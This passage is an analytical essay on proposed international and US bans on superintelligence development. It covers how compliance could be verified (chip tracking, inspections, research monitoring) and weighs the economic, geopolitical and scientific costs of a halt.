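The MIRI agreement gives governments 120 days to bring every group of more than 16 H100 chips into a monitored site, but Scher and colleagues set out a slower timetable in an appendix. Authorities would start monitoring sites with more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by the tenth day and those with more than 100 by the hundredth. Finding the smallest groups would take up to two years. Governments would rely on compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews with technicians and payments to people who hand over their chips.

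Large data centres are hard to hide. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers, which look odd beside such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

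These smaller sites could still break the ban. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s could reach the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, and 10,000 could reach it in just over one day. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined owner might even hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 of these chips.

Sales records help locate advanced AI chips, but they leave gaps. Of the 20.2 million chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work, enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each. Smugglers may already have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, according to Scher and colleagues.

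### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory that AI chips need, and ASML makes the essential lithography machines. In his 2025 talk, Scher guessed that about three factories produce nearly all the processors for AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. If a factory refused inspection, governments could halt its production.

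Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, though China is building its own supply chain. Taiwan's disputed status is another complication, but Taiwan already lets international inspectors into its nuclear plants without belonging to the nuclear treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

Governments could start practising verification before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using American export controls to test methods such as video inspections of data centres and audits of how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer.

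### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can already visit a data centre, count its chips and confirm that they are switched off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections "currently deployable", but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It is much harder to tell whether a working chip is training a new model or running an old one.

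One approach is to slow the connections between groups of chips. This would hinder large training runs, because chips training a model together must constantly exchange large updates, but it would allow ordinary use, because chips running a finished model exchange much less. Better methods for training across distant sites would weaken this safeguard, which is one reason the MIRI agreement restricts research on such methods. Under another approach, owners would declare their calculations and inspectors would repeat a sample to check them.

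*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six kinds of check that could each detect violations independently. Three rely on people and are nearly ready. The other three rely on monitoring devices or features built into chips, and states could probably evade them until researchers make substantial progress.

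| Method | Usable today? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Yes, above about 10,000 H100s | Smaller sites look ordinary |
| Sales records and tracking from the factory | Yes | Smuggling and chips sold earlier |
| Visits by inspectors | Yes | Inspectors must know where to go |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Yes | Somebody has to talk or make a mistake |
| Devices that record network traffic or power use | Still in development | Owners might disguise forbidden work |
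| Monitoring built into chips | Perhaps in two to five years | Today's chips are not secure against the states that own them |

The two-to-five-year estimate comes from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and others, and Scher and colleagues still considered it the most relevant estimate in late 2025. A year later, the technology remains at the research stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, but it doesn't address undeclared chips.

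The MIRI agreement allows up to 20 surprise inspections of suspected secret sites per country each year, with access within 24 hours. But its executive council has to approve each one unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own soil. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no such veto, although no country has ever demanded a surprise inspection under it. A veto would arouse suspicion, but the other side still wouldn't know what was inside the site.

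### Watching the researchers

A ban on research is harder to check than a ban on large training runs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small, and the MIRI agreement wouldn't require people to declare groups that small.

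Authorities would therefore have to monitor people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute to frontier research. Inspectors could interview them, track their job changes and place auditors in companies that used to develop AI. Scher examines 28 measures in all, including lie detectors, whose reliability scientists have not established.

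He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most useful against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI agreement offers whistleblowers and their families asylum but no reward, because a reward might look like paying citizens to betray their country.

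Inspectors could also check the code for large training runs for unfamiliar methods. Someone who made a discovery in secret would then need a large secret data centre to get the full benefit. Such inspections are a good safeguard against improvements that help only at large scale, but they do little against a discovery that lets a few chips do the work of thousands.

This system depends on employees, whom AI could replace. Once AI can do research by itself, a secret project needs only some chips and a copy of a capable model, so it may have no employees who could be interviewed or report it. Checking for forbidden research would then mean monitoring what people ask existing models to do, on every machine that can run them.

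American courts might also limit the ban. Scher pointed out in his talk that the courts have never settled whether the government can classify ideas about nuclear weapons from the moment somebody thinks of them. The main case, over a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, ended in 1979 when the government dropped it. The MIRI agreement relies on this classification doctrine as a precedent for restricting AI research.

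### A limit that has to keep falling

If better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, a fixed limit on training compute gets weaker every year. If methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 27 in three years. A training run at a limit of 10²⁴ operations would then match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. To hold ability constant, governments would have to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10²² operations.

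| Improvement each year | Improvement over three years | What a run of 10²⁴ would match today | Limit needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.4-fold | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²³ |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 6-fold | 216-fold | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ |

Current estimates of how much algorithms improve each year range from Gundlach's 1.5-fold for small models to Epoch's tenfold. Scher and colleagues use threefold. If AI made algorithm research about 1.6 times as fast, a threefold yearly improvement would become sixfold. But a ban would keep training runs small, and Gundlach's figures suggest that algorithms improve more slowly at that scale.

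The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall too. Sixteen H100s need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations but only 27 days to perform 3.7 × 10²². To preserve the two-year delay, governments would have to monitor any group with more than 0.6 of an H100, which includes even a single H100 and some weaker chips. With sixfold progress, the new limit on operations would be below the 10²² that the agreement lets anyone use without permission.

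Hidden sites would shrink as well. A task that takes 1,000 H100s 12 days today would need only 37 of them after three years of threefold annual progress, and those would fit easily in a shipping container.

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research mainly because they expect ordinary home computers to become dangerous eventually without such limits. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. The restrictions would therefore protect most people's privacy by limiting researchers' freedom.

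Critics can still fairly call the regime unbounded, because it begins with large training runs, then extends to chip design and to methods that might help people evade inspection. Scher also considers reviewing papers before publication, installing monitoring software on researchers' work computers and limiting code to 5 per cent of a model's training data. He warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

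The better the research ban worked, the less the rules would have to expand. Scher guesses that it would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold improvement would take at least ten years instead of one, and governments would rarely need to change the limits. If AI kept the research going in secret, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines. The limit on training can therefore stay fixed only if the research ban works, which is the hardest part of the proposal to verify.

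### Could a pause store up a jump?

A pause could create an overhang, meaning unused capacity that allows rapid progress once the restriction ends. Suppose governments stop large training runs for three years but let chips and methods improve at their earlier rates. Each year, the compute available for the largest run grows fourfold and methods become three times as efficient. Over three years, compute grows 64-fold and efficiency 27-fold, so a developer could then train a model with 1,728 times as much effective compute as the last one before the pause.

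AI would then end up roughly where it would have been without the pause, but it would get there within the time it takes to train one model. People would lose the chance to study the models in between, which is what a gradual takeoff is supposed to give them. The overhang depends on what continues during the pause:

| What continues for three years | Increase in effective compute at the end | Equivalent in earlier progress |
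|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 1,728-fold | 3 years |
| Chips only | 64-fold | 20 months |
| Methods only | 27-fold | 16 months |
| Methods at a tenth of their earlier pace | 1.4-fold | Under 2 months |

These figures hold only if a developer could use all the extra capacity at once. A run so much larger than any before it might fail for ordinary engineering reasons, so the real jump could be smaller. But companies could also use the same chips to run a huge number of AIs as researchers, which might start the feedback loop that the ban was meant to prevent.

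The MIRI agreement could partly address this problem by letting the United States and China cap yearly chip production, so that factories mainly replaced worn-out chips and no country built up a stockpile. But the cap is optional, and without it companies could keep buying chips to run existing models. Investment might still slow because nobody would need chips for large new training runs, but this depends on how much of the demand for chips comes from running those existing models. Miotti's treaty caps neither chip production nor research, so it would leave a larger overhang.

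Governments could also end the ban gradually. If they let effective compute rise fourfold every six months, developers would take nearly three years to use up a 1,728-fold overhang, and inspectors could examine the models at each step. A gradual end works only if governments still control the process when the ban ends. If the ban collapsed because a major country left, its rivals would have little reason to go slowly.

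Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, a harsher way to prevent a sudden breakout. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against the idea because people would lose the benefits of the AI they already use, but keeping the chips means some overhang always remains.

### Countries that refuse or cheat

Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone would give it about six months before others caught up. If China stopped too, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years. These figures measure the time needed to reach today's best models, and nobody knows how far those are from superintelligence. Chinese companies might take longer than six months if they could no longer learn from new American models.

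Neither government supports a halt. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that each government seemed to be retreating from ambitious regulation for fear of falling behind the other. Reliable verification could ease that fear, but it wouldn't persuade a government that simply wants to win. Baker and colleagues note that a frightening event can change minds quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did in the United States and the Soviet Union.

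Secret projects might begin before a treaty took effect. Scher worries that the United States and China would each set aside some chips and a few leading scientists if they knew a year ahead that inspectors were coming. He argues that cheating would be self-destructive, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill the people who built it too. This argument deters only governments that believe it, and a government that expected to control a superintelligence might see cheating as a chance at permanent dominance.

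The MIRI agreement starts with sanctions against violators and allows cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres as a last resort. It cites the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges in 2010 and the air strikes on its nuclear sites in 2025. Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the United States and China could, so the threat of attack is least credible against the two countries whose compliance matters most.

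A country could also leave openly after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips. A government that had decided to race would be unlikely to comply. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite years of sanctions.

### Nuclear and biological weapons as precedents

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked fairly well. Inspectors monitor more than 700 facilities with cameras, seals and radiation sensors, and only a few countries outside the original five nuclear powers have built a bomb. It helps that making the material for a bomb requires large, expensive plants. The treaty also lets countries without nuclear weapons use nuclear power, much as the MIRI agreement would let people keep using existing AI.

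A country can secretly break a ban that has no regular inspections, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons. After joining, the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist described the programme to British officials after he defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

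| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Large AI training runs | Research on AI methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | High, because of large plants | Low, since laboratories look alike | High now, but falling as methods improve | Low |
| Cost | Very high | Much lower | Very high at the frontier | Often low |
| Military value | Very high | Disputed | Potentially very high | Depends on the AI it produces |

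Large training runs are therefore more like nuclear weapons, while research on AI methods is more like biological weapons. As methods improve, training a system with a given ability takes fewer chips and becomes as easy to hide as a biological laboratory. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because it saw little military need for them. No major power regards advanced AI that way, which makes the comparison more worrying.

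The Soviet programme also suggests that whistleblowers, one of the few verification methods ready today, can be very slow to come forward. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, yet 14 years passed between the start of the treaty and the scientist's defection. A secret AI project could employ far fewer people, and if its methods improved threefold a year, its chips would be 27 times as useful after three years.

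## What would a ban cost the economy?

Even an enforceable ban on superintelligence would have an economic cost, because the AI it prevented might have made people richer. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, said that more capable AI could improve productivity and lower costs for American families, and that Congress would be giving up these benefits because of predictions about what AI might become. Common Dreams reports that President Trump told the United Nations he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution".

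The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), who criticizes the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. Scher and colleagues, who want an international halt, concede that a halt would mean giving up useful abilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

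These statements treat separate losses as one. People could lose AI they already use, or miss out on better AI that nobody builds. Investors could lose money on chips and data centres that are then underused. Castro says that AI's benefits are "already tangible", but this counts against a ban only if the ban takes existing systems away or stops people from improving them.

### Which proposals cause which loss

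| Proposal | AI in use today | Better AI | Chips and data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Kept | Mostly lost until the halt ends | Usable under inspection, but with less demand |
| Miotti | Mostly lost, if read literally | Lost until the cap rises | Mostly stranded |
| Aguirre | Mostly kept | Lost above a much higher cap | Mostly usable |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Disputed | Paused, then licensed; superintelligence banned | Depends on which models stay legal |
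| Moratorium on data centres | Kept | Slowed | New sites stopped, existing ones worth more |

The cost of the Sanders–Casar bill is the hardest to estimate, because it could be fairly low or extremely high depending on how courts interpret the word "automate". The bill's pause would apparently not affect models already on sale. But Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill also forbids anyone to possess or deploy a system with even one "precursor" trait. One such trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the sponsors say in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If a court agreed, businesses would lose the leading models they now pay for. A court could also decide that "automate" covers only research done without people, which would probably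 spare those models.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, according to Reason. This would cost the economy mainly by delaying better products. Amodei's proposed law would cost even less because it would only slow development. But safety experts quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) think it would still allow dangerous progress.

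### How much growth AI might bring

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, made one of the lowest forecasts of AI's economic gains in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of work that AI would take over by the savings it would bring. He judged that AI could affect about a fifth of tasks, and that companies would find it worthwhile to automate about a quarter of those within ten years, or about 5 per cent of all tasks. If the cost of doing them falls by about 15 per cent, the economy becomes roughly 0.7 per cent more productive over the decade. Extra investment brings the increase in output to around 1 per cent, or 0.1 percentage points a year.

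Acemoglu based his estimate of cost savings on experiments with early chatbots and coding assistants, and he left out new products and faster scientific discovery. Models that can complete a week's work should affect more tasks and save more on each. His method still works with larger numbers, and it can be used to identify the assumptions that an optimistic forecast requires.

An Oxford academic makes a similar calculation in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026). Manufacturing, law and banking together make up about 20 per cent of the American and British economies, so doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20 per cent. Child care, construction and hospitality would gain little. A 20 per cent gain is still large, though the academic presents it as a reason to doubt the enthusiasts. It would add 1.8 points a year to growth if spread over ten years,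 nearly doubling America's present rate of about 2 per cent, but only 0.6 points if spread over thirty. The case for pessimism therefore depends on how slowly the gains arrive, which the calculation doesn't address.

The same essay gives two much higher forecasts. Elon Musk expects AI to double American growth to more than 4 per cent next year, and Amodei has predicted growth of 10 to 15 per cent.

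Some models project even faster growth. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI examine whether AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, or around 30 per cent a year. Today, investment can add machines but not people, and a company that doubles its machines without doubling its staff gets less than twice the output. If AI could do people's work, investment would add workers too. Suppose that each dollar's worth of AI and equipment produces 50 cents of output a year after wear and tear, and that owners reinvest 60 per cent of it. The stock of AI and equipment then grows by 30 per cent a year, and so does output. More AI researchers would also improve the technology, which could raise growth further.

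That result requires AI to replace people almost everywhere. If customers still want human carers, or if building permits still take years, the remaining human work limits how fast the rest of the economy can grow. Erdil and Besiroglu find explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but they don't think anyone should be highly confident of it.

### What ten years' delay would cost

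If AI would have added *g* to the yearly growth rate for *T* years, output without it ends up lower by a fraction of 1 − *e*^(−*gT*), where *e* is about 2.718. The last column below gives the total loss over the decade, assuming the economy would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI.

| Growth AI would have added | A forecast close to this | Output after ten years without it | Total loss, in years of today's output |
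|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points a year | Acemoglu | 1% lower | 0.06 |
| 1 point | | 9.5% lower | 0.6 |
| 2 points | Musk, if sustained | 18% lower | 1.2 |
| 10 points | Amodei | 63% lower | 8.3 |
| 28 points | Explosive growth | 94% lower | 53 |

A ten-year ban would cost about three weeks of today's output in total under Acemoglu's forecast, and more than eight years' worth under Amodei's.

The forecasts that imply the largest losses from a ban also assume the most powerful AI. Growth of 30 per cent a year would require enormous numbers of AGIs working with little supervision, and the safety of such systems is in dispute. ITIF calls many of the most serious risks "speculative", but the largest benefits are speculative too, since both depend on AI that nobody has built. Likewise, supporters of a ban who expect superintelligence within a few years can't use Acemoglu's figure to show that preventing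 it would be cheap.

The table also overstates the cost of proposals that keep existing models, because it counts all of AI's contribution as lost. If half of a one-point gain in annual growth would come from businesses learning to use models they already have, a ban on new ones would leave output about 5 per cent lower after ten years instead of 9.5 per cent.

The loss also depends on what happens after the ban. If AI then adds a percentage point a year to growth indefinitely, but starts ten years late, output will stay 9.5 per cent below where it would have been without the ban. If AI instead brings a single gain, such as the 20 per cent in The Korea Times, the economy eventually gets all of it. A country could also catch up quickly by using better chips and methods accumulated during the ban. But the halt's designers want to prevent a sudden catch-up, and their restrictions on research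 would make the economic loss last longer.

### What businesses have gained so far

Businesses are buying AI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, gives outsiders their first detailed look at its sales. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Customers it already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's customers include more than half of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue.

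These figures measure what customers pay, not what they gain. A company might buy AI as an experiment or because its competitors do. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, writes in Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly and that the abilities they can use are still modest. AI has produced solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems, he says, but his own bank has no chatbot that can sort out a failed transfer. A few early adopters have AI that negotiates contracts and checks invoices against deliveries.

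In software, where AI is most advanced, output can also rise faster than its value. Anthropic's engineers now submit far more code, but the company warned in its own study that the code isn't necessarily better. Google's managers admit that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting.

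If Rajan is right, businesses could keep finding uses for today's models for years, so a ban that still allowed those models would cost little at first and more as the uses ran out. But his evidence is mostly anecdotal, and companies that increase their spending ninefold in a year don't seem to be struggling to find uses.

### Money already invested

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) uses investor guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to calculate that they plan to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Bank of America estimates that spending by the largest data-centre companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's Italian report *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The guidance and the estimate are unaudited forecasts, and some of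 the spending is not on AI.

A ban would strand only the investment that had no other use. If it took effect at the end of 2026 and left a quarter of that year's new capacity idle, the loss would be about $180 billion. Nothing would be stranded if existing models could keep every chip in use, but a ban on using those models could make most of the investment worthless. Companies haven't yet spent the money planned for 2027, so a ban would disappoint their shareholders, but the steel, electricity and engineers could go to other projects.

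Adding stranded investment to lost growth would count part of the same loss twice. A data centre is valuable because of what it will help to produce, and growth forecasts already include much of that production.

AI developers may be more exposed than the owners of the data centres. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.6 billion in 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Half-year figures in such filings are normally unaudited. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge caused by a rise in its own valuation. Its operating loss was $0.7 billion, and it made an operating profit in the second quarter.

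Anthropic could therefore probably support itself for a while by selling existing models, especially if it no longer had to pay for training. Its commitments to buy computing power are a bigger problem. The headline of Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, mentions a "$441 billion asterisk", which apparently refers to these commitments. Kahawatungu's total for named contracts is higher, at roughly $637 billion, perhaps because some of them state maximum amounts. Even the lower figure equals more than nine years of revenue at the second-quarter rate of $11.56 billion, or about $46 billion a year. Anthropic can honour such contracts only if its sales keep growing, and a ban on better models would make that growth much less likely.

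Investors could lose heavily even without a ban. Finance.ua reports that the four large companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results. Google, Meta and Amazon together had spent $45.2 billion more cash than they brought in, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. According to the essay in The Korea Times, the question is "when, not if" the AI bubble will burst. If it would burst anyway, a ban would bring some of the losses forward. It might reduce them by coming before companies borrowed even more, but it might also turn a gradual fall in share prices into a crash.

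### Losing ground to China

ITIF argues that the Sanders–Casar bill would "hand Beijing a strategic advantage" because China would not stop even if the United States did. Marcus calls a permanent, one-sided ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". Supporters of an international halt largely agree that a country that stopped alone would soon lose its lead.

Casar replied in September that "no one can win the AI arms race" (Common Dreams, *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*). He thinks US restrictions would show that the US was serious about a treaty. Sanders urged Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate one. American restraint might encourage China to agree, but would also give China less reason to offer anything in return.

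A mutual halt avoids much of this problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that such a halt can serve a country's own interests if the harm from losing control of a superintelligence would exceed the expected benefits of supremacy. Suppose, for example, that both countries have stopped and one government is considering cheating. It thinks it would win the race, with a 90 per cent chance of controlling the superintelligence and a 10 per cent chance of losing control. Cheating is then a bad bet only if losing control is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. If the chance of losing control is 50 per cent, cheating is a bad bet as long as losing control is worse than winning is good.

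A country that stops while its rival keeps racing gives up the potential benefits and remains exposed to whatever the rival builds. A government could therefore prefer a mutual halt but keep racing if the alternative were to stop alone. This makes it essential to verify that both sides have stopped, and inspectors can't yet find every small data centre or secret research project.

A verified halt would remove the fear of falling behind, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would still give up its technological lead. It would also lose the growth that better AI might have brought, even if China lost just as much. Rajan doubts that the lead is worth so much, because Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind and the top American companies keep overtaking one another. He therefore considers a permanent advantage unlikely for anyone. His argument makes ITIF's fear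 of a "decisive lead" for China less convincing, although a rival a few months behind could still move well ahead during a long American pause.

### Jobs a ban might protect

Slower AI could also give workers time to adapt. According to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), Sanders's separate bill against new data centres quotes Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The Oxford group behind the essay in The Korea Times estimates that up to half of all jobs in Britain and the United States are vulnerable to automation. AI might be able to do those jobs, but employers may not automate them.

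Evidence that AI is replacing workers is mixed so far. NDTV reports that entry-level hiring is slowing at Anthropic, but few companies use AI as heavily. Microsoft has offered voluntary departures to about 60,000 employees, but Finance.ua says this was to control the budget, in a quarter when Microsoft invested $45.2 billion. Companies may cut some jobs to pay for AI before it can do the work. The slow adoption that Rajan describes also makes sudden mass unemployment seem less likely for now.

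A ban on better models would not stop companies from replacing people with existing ones. Rajan expects banks to acquire much better chatbots soon, which would threaten customer-service jobs even if nobody trained another model. A limit on new data centres might do more to protect those jobs, because it would make AI more expensive to use. He thinks the resulting delay in adopting AI would give businesses time to redesign work around their employees instead of dismissing them. The higher price would also affect businesses that wanted to use AI to help their employees do more.

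The more jobs a ban could save, the more growth it would prevent. Acemoglu forecasts that companies will automate about 5 per cent of tasks in ten years, a change most workers would hardly notice. If AI instead eliminated half of entry-level office jobs within five years, it would probably also make each remaining worker far more productive. So nobody can reasonably claim that a ban would both prevent mass unemployment and cost almost nothing. Rajan suggests that governments could instead slow the replacement of workers by taxing companies' use of AI and subsidising training, but he says few have such policies.

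## What would a ban cost science and medicine?

A ten-year delay in a treatment costs money and leads to deaths the treatment could have prevented. Castro, the president of ITIF, put medical breakthroughs first among the benefits that more capable AI could bring. In September 2026, Amodei told the UN Security Council to expect "profound progress in the near future on diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

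Aguirre replies that people can have the benefits without AGI. He wants developers to build "Tool AI", which may be very capable but never combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Scientists could join several such tools into larger systems while keeping control of them. He expects this to transform medicine and speed up discovery.

Both sides can point to real discoveries. A ban would have prevented a discovery only if the discovery needed a frontier general model and the ban would have made that model unavailable.

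### Protein structures

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Its developers trained it for about 11 days on 64 of Google's chips, each with a peak speed of 123 trillion operations per second. The training therefore used at most about 7.5 × 10²¹ operations.

Later biological models are much larger. Evo 2, a model of DNA, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each letter, so Evo 2 took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

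| Model | Purpose | Operations in training | Under the MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Predicts protein structures | Under 10²² | No permission needed |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Predicts how proteins bind to drugs and DNA | About 4 × 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| ESM3 (2024) | Designs proteins | About 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited without an exception |
| Evo 2 (2025) | Models and generates DNA | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited without an exception |

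None of these four models is general-purpose, which supports Aguirre's reply. But a low limit on compute can stop specialised models too. Scientists could keep using all four, and their successors might qualify for the agreement's medical exception, though either the United States or China could veto it. Every model in the table falls below the American bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ is 100 times higher.

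AlphaFold also had the unusual advantage of training on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. Few fields have so much reliable data on one well-defined problem, so AlphaFold's success doesn't show that specialised models could do as well everywhere.

### The enzyme system that Claude found

In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) described a search with no such well-defined target. The company's scientists asked Claude to look for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed 3,500 candidate systems to 20, according to Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026). One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside an enzyme in a virus that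 infects bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why ordinary software might miss the repeats. Such software sorts genes by features that researchers choose beforehand, so it overlooks oddities they didn't anticipate. A human expert can notice an oddity but can't read billions of sequences. Claude found the repeats by reading the DNA directly.

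But people had already found much of the system. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that a 2021 study had described the enzyme and a stretch of DNA next to it that doesn't code for a protein. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. His group hadn't published this work.

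Mestre had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports his worry that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot see them. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) presents the dispute as a doubt about whether Claude worked independently, which outsiders can't settle without knowing what Claude learned from.

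Mestre's 2022 discovery came before Anthropic had released any version of Claude, so finding the enzymes did not require a frontier model. The model's advantage was speed, since an expert would have needed weeks or months to choose the 20 candidates, according to Hindustan Times. Comparing Claude's 21 hours with Mestre's four years would be misleading, because his group was studying the enzymes as well as searching for them.

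Aguirre's rules might have slowed this search, because the agents were general, skilled and largely autonomous. If a scientist had judged the 3,500 candidates instead, at ten minutes each, the work would have taken about 15 working weeks. That would delay a single discovery by only a few months, but the loss is serious if laboratories run hundreds of such searches. The MIRI agreement would let Anthropic keep using the same model, so it would prevent only searches that need a better one.

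The medical value of the discovery is unknown. Anthropic doesn't know what the system does, and other scientists haven't yet reviewed the results. Diario TI points out that a resemblance to CRISPR doesn't show that the system can edit genes. Scientists first noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987, but regulators didn't approve a treatment based on it until 2023.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The strongest case for general models comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits an unreleased frontier model and says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372, or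 about 6 per cent of the roughly 4,000 problems the model attempted.

About 42 per cent of the main results are easier to trust because they come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. But this check only confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the code. As of 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that those statements matched the original problems.

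Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge examined OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and found that the Lean code did not match the written argument. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but by a different route.

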